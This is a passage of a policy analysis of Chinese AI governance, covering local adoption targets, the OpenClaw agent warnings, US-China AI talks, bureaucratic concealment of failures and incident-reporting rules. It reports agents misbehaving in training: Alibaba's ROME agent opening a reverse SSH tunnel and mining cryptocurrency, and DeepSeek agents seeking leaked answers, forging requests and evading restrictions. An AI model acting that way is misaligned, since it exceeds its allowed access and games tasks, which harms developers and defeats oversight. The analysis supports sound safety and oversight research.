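| 2027 | Over 70% | Over 80% |
| 2030 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The city's executive vice-mayor leads the work, with an office in the local planning commission. The plan names the bureaus responsible for each task. For example, the education commission has to bring AI into schools, and the health commission into clinics.

Managers of state-owned companies have a more personal incentive. When the city assesses them, it counts AI spending from their research budgets as profit. A manager who spends 10 million yuan on AI research reports 10 million less in profit, but the assessors add it back, so the spending doesn't hurt the manager's assessment even if the project fails.

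In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government followed this with a five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its 13 indicators include these six.

| Indicator | 2025 | Target for 2030 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power the city can allocate, in petaflops | 30,000 | 150,000 | Expected |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Expected |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Expected |
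| Adoption of smart devices and agents | Not given | 90% | Expected |
| Illegal information in training data | Not given | At most 5% | Binding |
| Generated content that passes inspection | Not given | At least 90% | Binding |

In Chinese planning, an expected target is one that officials hope the market will reach with their help, while a binding target is one the government must meet. The adoption target is only expected, so it is a weaker commitment than it sounds. The only two binding indicators concern content, and their figures match thresholds in the national standard for registering chatbots. None of the 13 indicators measures whether people can interrupt an agent or whether a model deceives its testers.

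The city also promised 70 percent adoption by 2026 without publishing a rate for 2025. It plans to build a system for measuring the AI economy and to review its progress halfway through the plan and at the end. A bureau under pressure can choose a generous definition of adoption until officials agree on what to count.

### Subsidies, vouchers and the pressure on developers

Chongqing aims to be one of the leading places in China by 2035 for using AI in industry, government and public services. Only a few places can reach a goal like this, so local governments compete with each other. The north-eastern province of Liaoning planned an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, and Chongqing wants one worth 250 billion by 2030. Singer and Sheehan attribute the surge of local projects partly to officials who want to attract investment and look competent. According to the Jamestown Foundation,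 some of the waste that Chinese sceptics complain about is in local projects like these.

Governments in this competition often issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Chongqing plans to issue more of them and to try out vouchers for data storage, data transfer and tokens. It encourages its districts to offer one-person companies cheaper rent and free desks. It also wants to track how many tokens people use. Token use would be a poor measure of success because an agent stuck repeating itself can use more tokens than one that finishes the job.

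National ministries have also set numerical goals. A manufacturing plan, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 companies to serve as examples.

Developers probably feel this pressure mainly through their customers. A hospital or state company that has to adopt AI gives the contract to a developer with a finished product while a more careful one is still testing. The State Council has also told officials to tolerate trial and error in AI applications. This could make them more willing to admit that a project failed, but also less careful about starting one.

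These documents show that officials have reasons to hurry developers, but they don't show that any developer has launched a model too early as a result. There is also less pressure to train new models than to put models to use. A bureau can meet its target with last year's model, and an older model whose faults are well known may be the safer choice.

### The OpenClaw episode

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer, where it can read files, browse the web and send messages. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and users there called running it "raising lobsters", after its lobster mascot. Concordia AI traced how China's national bodies reacted.

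| Date in 2026 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | The industry ministry's vulnerability database | Warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions |
| Mid-March | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team | Warned of hidden commands in web pages, malicious plugins and agents that misread what users want |
| About a week later | Ministry of State Security | Published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation |
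| 20 March | TC260 | Announced a working group on AI safety |
| 4 April | TC260 | Made agent safety one of its priorities for the year |

The warnings reached a large audience. A post about the security ministry's manual drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal. A government-backed industry alliance began testing the cloud platforms that host OpenClaw.

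None of the responses Concordia describes was a ban. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said a good agent should be "an honest risk communicator" as well as a capable worker. His agency is part of the planning commission, which coordinates AI Plus, so he had a reason to prefer improving agents to limiting their number.

Local governments continued to promote this kind of software. In its July plan, Chongqing promised to help one-person companies install open-source agents and offered safety and compliance checks as part of the same service. The city also wants developers to build on Chinese open-source agent frameworks and to let agents practise new skills in a sandbox. So the warnings seem to have changed how Chongqing promotes agents without reducing its enthusiasm for them.

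The episode is some evidence that the party-state can learn quickly from wide use. A draft guide came only about two months after the first warning, whereas loss of control had no binding testing rule after two years. But OpenClaw's problems were easy to notice, because attackers exploited known weaknesses and users could see when an agent misunderstood them. Users would have no such problems to report with a model that behaved well until it had enough access to do serious damage.

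### Stronger models or wider use

AI Plus arguably makes a catastrophic loss of control less likely. Under its headline targets, officials get credit for getting people to use AI, not for training a model that beats OpenAI's. A South China Morning Post commentary notes that the directive "stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) warns against assuming the two countries have the same goals. It says the United States leads in larger and more sophisticated agentic models and China in AI for physical machines. Computing power is also scarce in China, and a chip that is serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time.

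However, AI Plus also covers frontier models. The State Council asks for new model architectures, more efficient training, better performance on complex tasks and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. Widespread use also helps pay for stronger models.

Chongqing's plan goes further than the national text. It supports an institute for artificial general intelligence and research on systems that learn and evolve by themselves, and it encourages companies to build agents with the same abilities. This is worrying because Shanghai AI Laboratory found unsafe shortcuts in agents of this kind. Less than two months after Chongqing published its plan, TC260 listed signs of self-improvement as a danger. The plan also includes research on aligning models with human values and on limits for highly autonomous agents, but it sets no targets for either.

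Wider use also exposes more people to failures. Suppose agents do something harmful that nobody asked for once in every 100,000 tasks. If Chinese users give agents 10 million tasks a day, 100 such incidents happen each day. If the number of tasks grows tenfold, developers have to cut the failure rate to one in a million to keep incidents at 100 a day. Raising adoption from 70 to 90 percent adds less than a third to the number of users, so most of the extra exposure would come from people giving agents more work and wider permissions, which the targets do not measure.

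Most of these incidents would be small, and developers could learn from them. The danger is greater when many organisations depend on the same model, because one fault can then appear in hospitals, factories and government offices at once. Singer and Sheehan report that local governments and state companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in 2025, and that doctors used them to help plan treatment. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer suggests that other governments study China as a live experiment in rapid adoption, including how it can fail.

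On balance, the targets probably shift some effort from frontier development to deployment. This should modestly reduce the chance that a Chinese developer is the first to build a system nobody can control, but it would make the consequences worse if such a system, Chinese or foreign, spread through an economy full of connected agents.

### How Beijing answered calls for a slowdown

Chinese leaders have said an AI race is dangerous. In January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition between countries over AI would become a "grey rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He also compared AI safety to the brakes of a car, which a driver must trust before pressing the accelerator. In this comparison safety allows a country to go faster, so his warning is compatible with rapid development.

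In 2026, American developers began to ask for something closer to a slowdown. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies asked Washington to help control the pace of the AI race (Hajdari 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation.

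But the essay was also hostile to China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). He asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

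Beijing first responded angrily. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China Daily said the American companies' plan to coordinate was like a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to a Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia.

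Guo was milder on 15 September. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), he said that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no country or company could find a solution alone. He did not offer to slow development. People outside the government seem more open to a slowdown. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment find that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of the idea but do not reject it outright, much like their American counterparts.

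Beijing's refusal is weak evidence about what it would do if Washington made a fairer offer. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing while America restricted China's access to chips, and a government that cared deeply about misalignment could still turn that down. Even without the chip controls, a slowdown that bound both countries equally would tend to preserve the American lead. To accept one, the Chinese government would have to value reducing the risk more than having a chance to catch up, and it has not said that it does. President Trump took a similar position the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

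The best evidence that Beijing will accept a delay comes from 2023, when Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. They released several major products once the rules took effect in August. Officials accepted this delay even though ChatGPT had recently made China feel behind. But the delay applied only to public launches, and a slowdown to prevent misalignment would also have to cover training.

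### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer and Sheehan report that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted mostly of foreign affairs officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled. That November, both presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office in 2025, a second round never took place, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

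Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. The two governments can agree to prevent this kind of misuse without limiting themselves. Fudan University called chip exports the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the talks, which suggests that some Chinese experts closely connect safety with access to technology.

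By the autumn, the agenda had moved closer to the subject of misalignment. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. At their summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

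In November Bessent said the United States and China expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). He said either side would also be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet for the third time that year, but wanted no illusions about the two sides' differences on AI.

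These plans could reduce the risk somewhat. A warning might help one country contain an agent that had escaped in the other, if the developer first told its own government. Sharing test methods would help Chinese regulators, who have few reliable tests for deception. But nothing on Bessent's list would limit how fast either country trains new models, and sharing test methods does not oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails. The dialogue shows that Beijing will talk about losing control of AI, but it has not yet had to accept slower growth or a weaker position against the United States to do so.

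## Studies of concealed bad news, and the reporting of AI failures

The Chinese government can warn the US government about an escaped AI agent only if someone in China reports it to the Chinese government first. Research on Chinese government gives reason to doubt that this would happen quickly, because officials have often hidden failures from their superiors. Most of this research is about corruption, accidents and air pollution. It applies only partly to AI, because the people who would notice a misaligned model are company engineers, whose incentives differ from those of officials.

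### Why officials hide failures

China has five levels of government, and the leaders at each level decide the promotions of leaders one level down. They score their subordinates against a list of targets. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) cites internal scoring rules from several provinces in which GDP growth was worth 10 points out of 350 and clean government was worth 30. Some targets work as vetoes, so an official who fails to prevent protests or root out corruption may lose a promotion even with good marks everywhere else.

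Reporting a failure hurts such an official, while hiding it does so only if someone finds out. The official's superior wants to hear about scandals below before they grow, but also has a boss to hide things from. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) considers the problem especially severe in China, because promotion depends heavily on GDP growth and the leadership has little access to other sources, such as a free press or open protest, for checking the figures.

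The worst known case is the famine of 1959 to 1961. Pan and Chen cite research by Kung and Chen, who found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain procurement figures, and that more people died as a result.

### Complaints that never reached the province

In December 2014 someone leaked the e-mails of the propaganda department of one prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county. Part of the department's job was to collect complaints that people posted online and report them to the province. It sent some reports to the province and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare the two sets. Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 different complaints and sent 590 of them, or 42 percent, to the province.

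Some complaints, such as those about a smelly rubbish depot, are too minor to need the province's attention, so that figure does not measure concealment. The evidence of concealment is that the department was less likely to pass on accusations of embezzlement, graft or violence by the prefecture's own government than complaints about schools or pollution. It also protected county governments that had workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders, but was more likely to pass on accusations against counties without such ties.

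According to Stanford News (2018), Pan and Chen also checked more innocent explanations, such as officials thinking some complaints were hearsay or too minor to report to their superiors. These would not easily explain why a county's political connections made a difference.

The department mostly omitted information and seldom falsified it. Omission is safer for officials, because a department that sends regular reports has formally done its duty. Most of the complaints stayed online, on websites the prefecture could not censor. Provincial officials could have read them there, but they relied on the department to do so, and the prefecture's leaders controlled the career of the department's head.

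The study covers one prefecture and only its e-mails, so the province may have learned more by telephone. Pan and Chen reply that other channels would have made hiding things riskier, yet the department still hid them. The prefecture also seems fairly typical. Of the 54 others they sampled, 45 had the same career incentives, with prefecture leaders who could still be promoted and provincial leaders who had already reached a senior party rank.

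### Death ceilings and pollution monitors

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied accidental deaths, which should be harder to hide than complaints. From 2004 Beijing gave each province yearly ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding one hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. If officials had reported honestly, about as many provinces should have finished slightly above a ceiling as slightly below it, but far fewer finished slightly above.

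A break exactly at the ceiling suggests that somebody adjusted the figures, though some of it could reflect real effort, if a province near its limit closed dangerous mines in December. Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives of their own. The ceilings may therefore have both saved lives and corrupted the statistics. A limit on the number of AI incidents per company or city would probably also reduce real harm while making the reported figures less reliable.

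The pollution study gives more reason for hope. Local staff helped produce China's air quality readings until the central government introduced monitors that reported automatically. Cities switched to the new monitors on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch. There was no reason for the air to get dirtier on the day of the switch, so a sudden jump in the readings would suggest earlier tampering.

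Reported levels of PM10, small particles in the air, rose by 35 percent immediately after the change and stayed high. The American Economic Association's summary of the study gives an average rise of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The study estimated a rise in more than 70 percent of cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33 cities, so the tampering was not limited to a few officials.

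Greenstone and colleagues found that the gap between the old and new readings was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. The dirtier cities had the most to hide, which suggests that the gap was not purely technical, though new instruments might read higher than old ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that the false readings had left people less protected than they wanted to be.

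The central government can evidently reduce concealment when it measures something itself, as it did with air pollution. That required a reliable instrument and leaders who wanted the true figure.

### SARS and COVID-19

An escaped AI agent is more like an epidemic than like corruption, because the damage grows while officials wait. SARS appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang recounts in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) that an expert report marked top secret reached the provincial health bureau in late January. It went unopened for three days because nobody authorized to read it was available. In April 2003 a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the number of hidden cases in Beijing's hospitals. The health minister and the city's mayor soon lost their posts.

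China then built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre. It should have prevented a repetition, but it worked badly in Wuhan at the end of 2019, when local health officials still controlled which cases of the new pneumonia the hospitals reported. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. The authorities did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January 2020.

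Local officials were only one cause of the delay. Wuhan's mayor said on state television that he had needed permission from above to release information. In *When COVID-19 Meets Centralized, Personalized Power* (2020), Yuen Yuen Ang linked both the early silence and the later forceful response to the concentration of power under Xi.

The disease reporting system and the pollution monitors had the same purpose. Their results differed most likely because the monitors send readings automatically, while a doctor has to decide to report a case and someone can pressure the doctor not to.

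### Who would have to report a misaligned model

A company's engineers are the first to see a model misbehave, and party superiors do not decide their promotions. They also have a practical reason to look for reward hacking, the most common kind of misbehavior, because a model that cheats on its training tasks has not learned to do them. A county official, by contrast, gains nothing by discovering a scandal.

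Telling anyone outside the company is different, because the news could delay a launch, worry investors and bring in the regulators. It would also have to pass through several people. Suppose an engineer tells a manager, the manager tells the company's leaders, the company tells the provincial cyberspace office, and the office tells the CAC in Beijing. If each of them passes on 80 percent of the bad news, only 41 percent reaches Beijing. The provincial office may be especially likely to hold back bad news where the local government has staked its reputation on AI targets.

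Several rules require companies to report incidents, and the strictest general one is the CAC's regulation on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. A company must report a relatively serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. A company faces heavier punishment if it causes grave harm by hiding an incident or reporting it late. One that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but it protects the company more than an engineer who wants to speak up against its wishes. The Future of Life Institute gave Chinese developers very low governance grades, partly because of weak protection for whistleblowers.

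Under the AI emergency guidelines of September 2025, as AI Safety in China describes them, a company prepares a response team, rules for escalating problems, and drills. It monitors its model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, it classifies the incident, contains it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notifies regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards it reviews what happened.

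The guidelines' weakness is their classification, which counts tampering with a model as a cyberattack but has no category for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. They rate severity by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. A model that deceived its engineers during training would score close to zero on all of these, however alarming the behaviour was.

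| Event | Would a company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot produces illegal political content | Yes, under the 2023 rules on generative AI |
| A service leaks many users' personal data | Yes |
| An agent in training breaks into another company and does serious damage | Probably, as a cybersecurity incident |
| An agent in training misuses its developer's own computers | Probably only if the damage is large |
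| A model hides its abilities from its testers, with no other damage | No clear duty |

So the duty to report is weakest for the events that would give the earliest warning of misalignment.

### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to Alibaba, gives the most detailed Chinese disclosure of such an event. While the team was training ROME, an open-source agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included probes of the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

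The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured server or an intruder. But the violations came back irregularly over several training runs. The engineers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs recorded it starting the actions.

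In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system that lets an outside computer in past the firewall. It also diverted graphics chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for these actions, and they didn't help with the assigned tasks. The team calls them side effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the developer rewards success.

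This fits the definition of misalignment well, although it doesn't show that the agent wanted money or planned to escape. The account comes from the team itself, and no outside investigator has published a check of the logs.

The engineers responded by tightening restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). They also grouped the failures in their data, with one group covering deception, such as hiding a side goal or manipulating logs. They then built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job that an agent could finish faster by altering protected system files, and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour. In the same passage they admit that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

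The account was public by 7 March 2026, when Axios reported it. The team does not give dates for the alerts, so the length of the delay is unknown. Its account also does not mention a report to a regulator. The emergency guidelines might not have required one, since the main loss was some of the team's own computing time.

The people training the agent learned of the problem from automatic alerts from a firewall that another part of Alibaba ran. Without the alerts, they might have noticed only a larger bill. The pollution study suggests how Beijing could use automatic monitoring. It could require developers to keep tamper-proof logs of network traffic and chip use during training, and to send serious alerts to an outside body automatically. Such a system would catch an agent that opens tunnels or takes computing power. It would miss a model that only gives its testers false answers, because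 no instrument detects deception as reliably as a particle counter measures pollution. Regulators would also see a good deal of commercially valuable information, which developers would resist.

### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek made a similar disclosure in September 2026. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the company trains and tests its agents. One unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so even rare misbehaviour appears regularly.

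Some agents looked for answers the system had left behind, instead of solving the task. Some tried to forge requests from users. DeepSeek then restricted access to certain files and connections. An agent tried to get around the restrictions, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. Others searched for ready-made solutions outside the sandbox.

Huang and colleagues distinguish this from accidents. In one accident, an agent meant to attack a practice target ran the attack on its own machine and crashed it. The researchers conclude that checking an agent's final answer can't reliably show whether it solved the task as intended, and that their new controls address only part of the problem.

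The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote the paper, so in this case the bad news reached the top of the company and the company published it. But the paper mainly describes an impressive piece of engineering, and the misbehaviour takes up about a page. Alibaba's team likewise put its account in the middle of a long paper about a new model. Both companies disclosed problems they had found in training and could present as partly solved. Neither case shows what a Chinese developer would do about a serious failure in a product millions of people were already using, where disclosure would do the company much more legal and commercial harm.

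### American developers also disclose late

OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents as the probable attackers in the Hugging Face break-in. As in the ROME case, the delay looks more like ignorance than concealment. Better monitoring might have shortened it, but a reporting rule would not have, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter private, because the victim was another company with its own records and reasons to investigate. The ROME team was under less pressure to disclose, since the harm it described fell mainly on its own side. Its disclosure was therefore more voluntary, though it also had much less to admit.

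American companies have sometimes kept bad news quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. The company told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The breach had nothing to do with misalignment, but the company's motive for silence, protecting its reputation, would also apply to a misbehaving model.

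American rules also have gaps. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. China's four-hour deadline is far shorter, but its emergency guidelines have no category for this kind of deception. California's definition of an incident is also narrow, and may not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

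The United States and China differ more in what happens when a company stays silent. American reporters can publish a leak, and a company harmed by the failure can sue or go to the press. In China, outside pressure sometimes forces the truth out, as it did after the Wenzhou rail crash of 2011, but editors and employees who apply that pressure take a greater risk. Concealment is therefore likely to last longer in China, even if companies in both countries are equally tempted to hide failures. Counts of published incidents cannot test this, because a developer that discloses five failures looks worse than one that had fifty and disclosed none.

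## How the state responded to earlier technology scandals

When a failure does become public, the Chinese government can respond quickly and harshly. It did so after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan and a high-speed rail collision near Wenzhou, both in 2011, news of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies in 2018, and the fatal crash of a Xiaomi SU7 electric car in 2025.

| Case | Rule in place beforehand | How the matter became public | First strong action | What lasted |
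|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | A ban without a criminal penalty | An American magazine, then He himself | An immediate investigation | A criminal law |
| Wenzhou | Rules on approving equipment, which the railway ministry broke | Passengers and onlookers, online | Dismissals within a day | A separate regulator |
| Xiaomi | A notice one month old | Social media | New limits after 18 days | Binding standards, from 2027 |
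| Fukushima | Older nuclear safety rules | News from Japan | A pause in approvals after five days | Stricter designs and a limit on sites |

In each of the four cases, experts partly understood the technology's dangers, and outsiders can date the central government's response. These criteria favour cases in which the state reacted and leave out failures that officials successfully hid, so the cases can show how the state reacts but not how often.

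One kind of counter-example would be a dangerous technology that Beijing stopped before anyone was harmed. The halt to Ant's stock market listing in 2020 comes close, although the danger was financial. Another would be a public scandal that changed little. China's vaccine industry may be an example. The State Council tightened vaccine rules in 2016 after police exposed a trade in badly stored vaccines, but two years later inspectors found that a large manufacturer had falsified production records.

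### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited the DNA of human embryos in an attempt to make the children immune to HIV. The health ministry had banned such work for reproduction since 2003, but the ban carried no criminal penalty. Enforcement depended on ethics committees, and provincial investigators later found that He had forged a committee's approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not make them public.

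On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review reported finding registration papers for He Jiankui's gene-editing trial. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls. The authorities began investigating immediately (Zhang Yangfei, *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*, 2019). Thirteen months later, a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined 3 million yuan, or $430,000 (Xinhua, *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial*, 2019). He also received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine (MIT Technology Review, *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies*).

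The court used a charge of illegal medical practice because no criminal law dealt specifically with editing a baby's genes. Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, made implanting an edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The legal change has lasted, but it came too late to prevent the experiment. The birth of a third edited child became public only with the verdict, Rappler noted. The United States had tried to block such trials in advance. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for them.

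The weak point in China's oversight was that nobody verified an approval document. The 2026 ethics rule for AI research has a similar weakness, because the developer's own committee usually does the first review.

### The Wenzhou rail collision

On 23 July 2011 lightning disabled a high-speed train near the city of Wenzhou and damaged the signalling equipment, which continued to show the track as clear. A second train ran into the first. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172, according to China Daily's *54 punished over train crash in July* (2011).

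The equipment should have stopped all traffic when it lost reliable information. China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011) reported that investigators found "serious design flaws" in it and traced the design to a subsidiary of the state signalling company. Investigators also found that the railway ministry had let the equipment into service without proper review. The ministry was a poor judge of the risk because it both ran and regulated the railways. High-speed rail was also a prestige project that had once ranked alongside the manned space programme, according to an Associated Press report in MCLC's *54 officials blamed for train crash*.

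Passengers posted messages from the wreck, and people online accused the authorities of a cover-up when workers buried part of a carriage at the site. The government dismissed three regional railway officials within a day. In August it lowered train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines while inspectors checked the network.

The government took longer to give an honest account of the crash. Shine's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash* reports that people had expected the investigation's findings by mid-September. The legal deadline of 20 November also passed, and state media complained. When the State Council discussed the findings on 28 December, it held 54 people responsible. It also criticised the railway ministry, which it said "did not issue information quickly", according to The Financial Express' *China blames design flaws for rail crash* (2011).

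The number 54 makes the punishment look harsher than it was. Two of the three people most responsible, including the former minister Liu Zhijun, had already lost their posts in corruption investigations before the crash. The third, the head of the signalling company, had died of a heart attack in August (Xin, 2011, *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*). A court later gave Liu a suspended death sentence for bribery and abuse of power, not for the crash. Still, Germany treated individuals more leniently after a high-speed train derailed at Eschede in 1998 and killed 101 people. The trial of three engineers ended in 2003 with payments and no convictions.

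The more important change came in March 2013, when the government abolished the railway ministry and gave regulation and operation to separate bodies. The crash was one reason for this, along with debt and corruption. The speed limits were less permanent, and some trains returned to 350 kilometres per hour in 2017.

Like the old railway ministry, the bodies that oversee AI are responsible for growth or national prestige as well as safety. The state partly corrected the ministry's conflict of interest only after the Wenzhou train crash had killed 40 people.

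### The Xiaomi crash and the rules on driver assistance

Driver assistance is the closest of these technologies to AI models, because its software learns from data and then acts in the physical world. Fierce competition also pushed companies selling it to promise too much. In February 2025 BYD put free "smart driving" features on at least 21 affordable car models, and rivals followed, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online.

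Regulators had seen some of the danger before the Xiaomi crash. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes a notice on driver assistance and remote software updates that the industry ministry and the market regulator issued on 25 February, a month before the crash.

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres per hour on an expressway in Anhui province with its assisted-driving mode on. Xiaomi said the car detected an obstacle at some roadworks, warned the driver and handed over control (Malay Mail, 2025). Seconds later it hit a concrete barrier, killing three university students.

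After a Xiaomi SU7 crash killed three people on a Chinese highway, claims spread on social media that the car's doors would not open. Xiaomi responded on 1 April with a timeline based on data it had given the police (CarNewsChina, *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway*, 2025). The public therefore learned the technical details from the company whose product was under investigation.

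On 16 April, the industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance. Carmakers also had to test software updates thoroughly and get approval before sending them to cars already on the road. Police had warned two days earlier that misleading advertisements could bring fines of five to ten times the advertisement's cost, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*.

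The ministry imposed the same limits on competing carmakers at one meeting, which is a real example of the safety floor in the race model.

In September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars, nearly a third of the SU7s it had delivered. Regulators had found that the software could mishandle certain extreme situations, and the remedy was a remote update, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. American regulators were slower with Tesla. The first widely known American death involving its Autopilot system was in May 2016, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars over the system's safeguards.

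China had a warning before the Xiaomi crash. In August 2021 an entrepreneur, Lin Wenqin, died in a Nio car with assisted driving switched on, and Chinese media covered the case widely. Beijing did not issue a binding national standard for such systems until nearly five years later.

That standard appeared in early July 2026. It covers what the systems must do, how they record data and how carmakers train users, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the Xiaomi crash. During that gap, in October 2025, a Changan car on assisted driving hit a broken-down truck and killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

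Adoption of assisted driving kept rising after the rules were tightened. The share of new cars with the technology was 63 percent in the first seven months of 2025, according to Caixin's *China Drafts Rule to Disable Assisted Driving Systems for Inattentive Drivers* (2025), and 70 percent in 2026. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) describes the final standard as groundwork for large-scale sales of smart vehicles. Beijing wanted assisted driving to become both safer and more widely used, and it now has similar aims for companies' use of AI agents.

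A second mandatory standard, which takes effect in July 2027, covers cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. These cars must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human driver. Carmakers must test them in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads. Assessors then examine the company's capabilities, review its safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and run tests to confirm the results. Xiaomi was among 18 vehicle makers that helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

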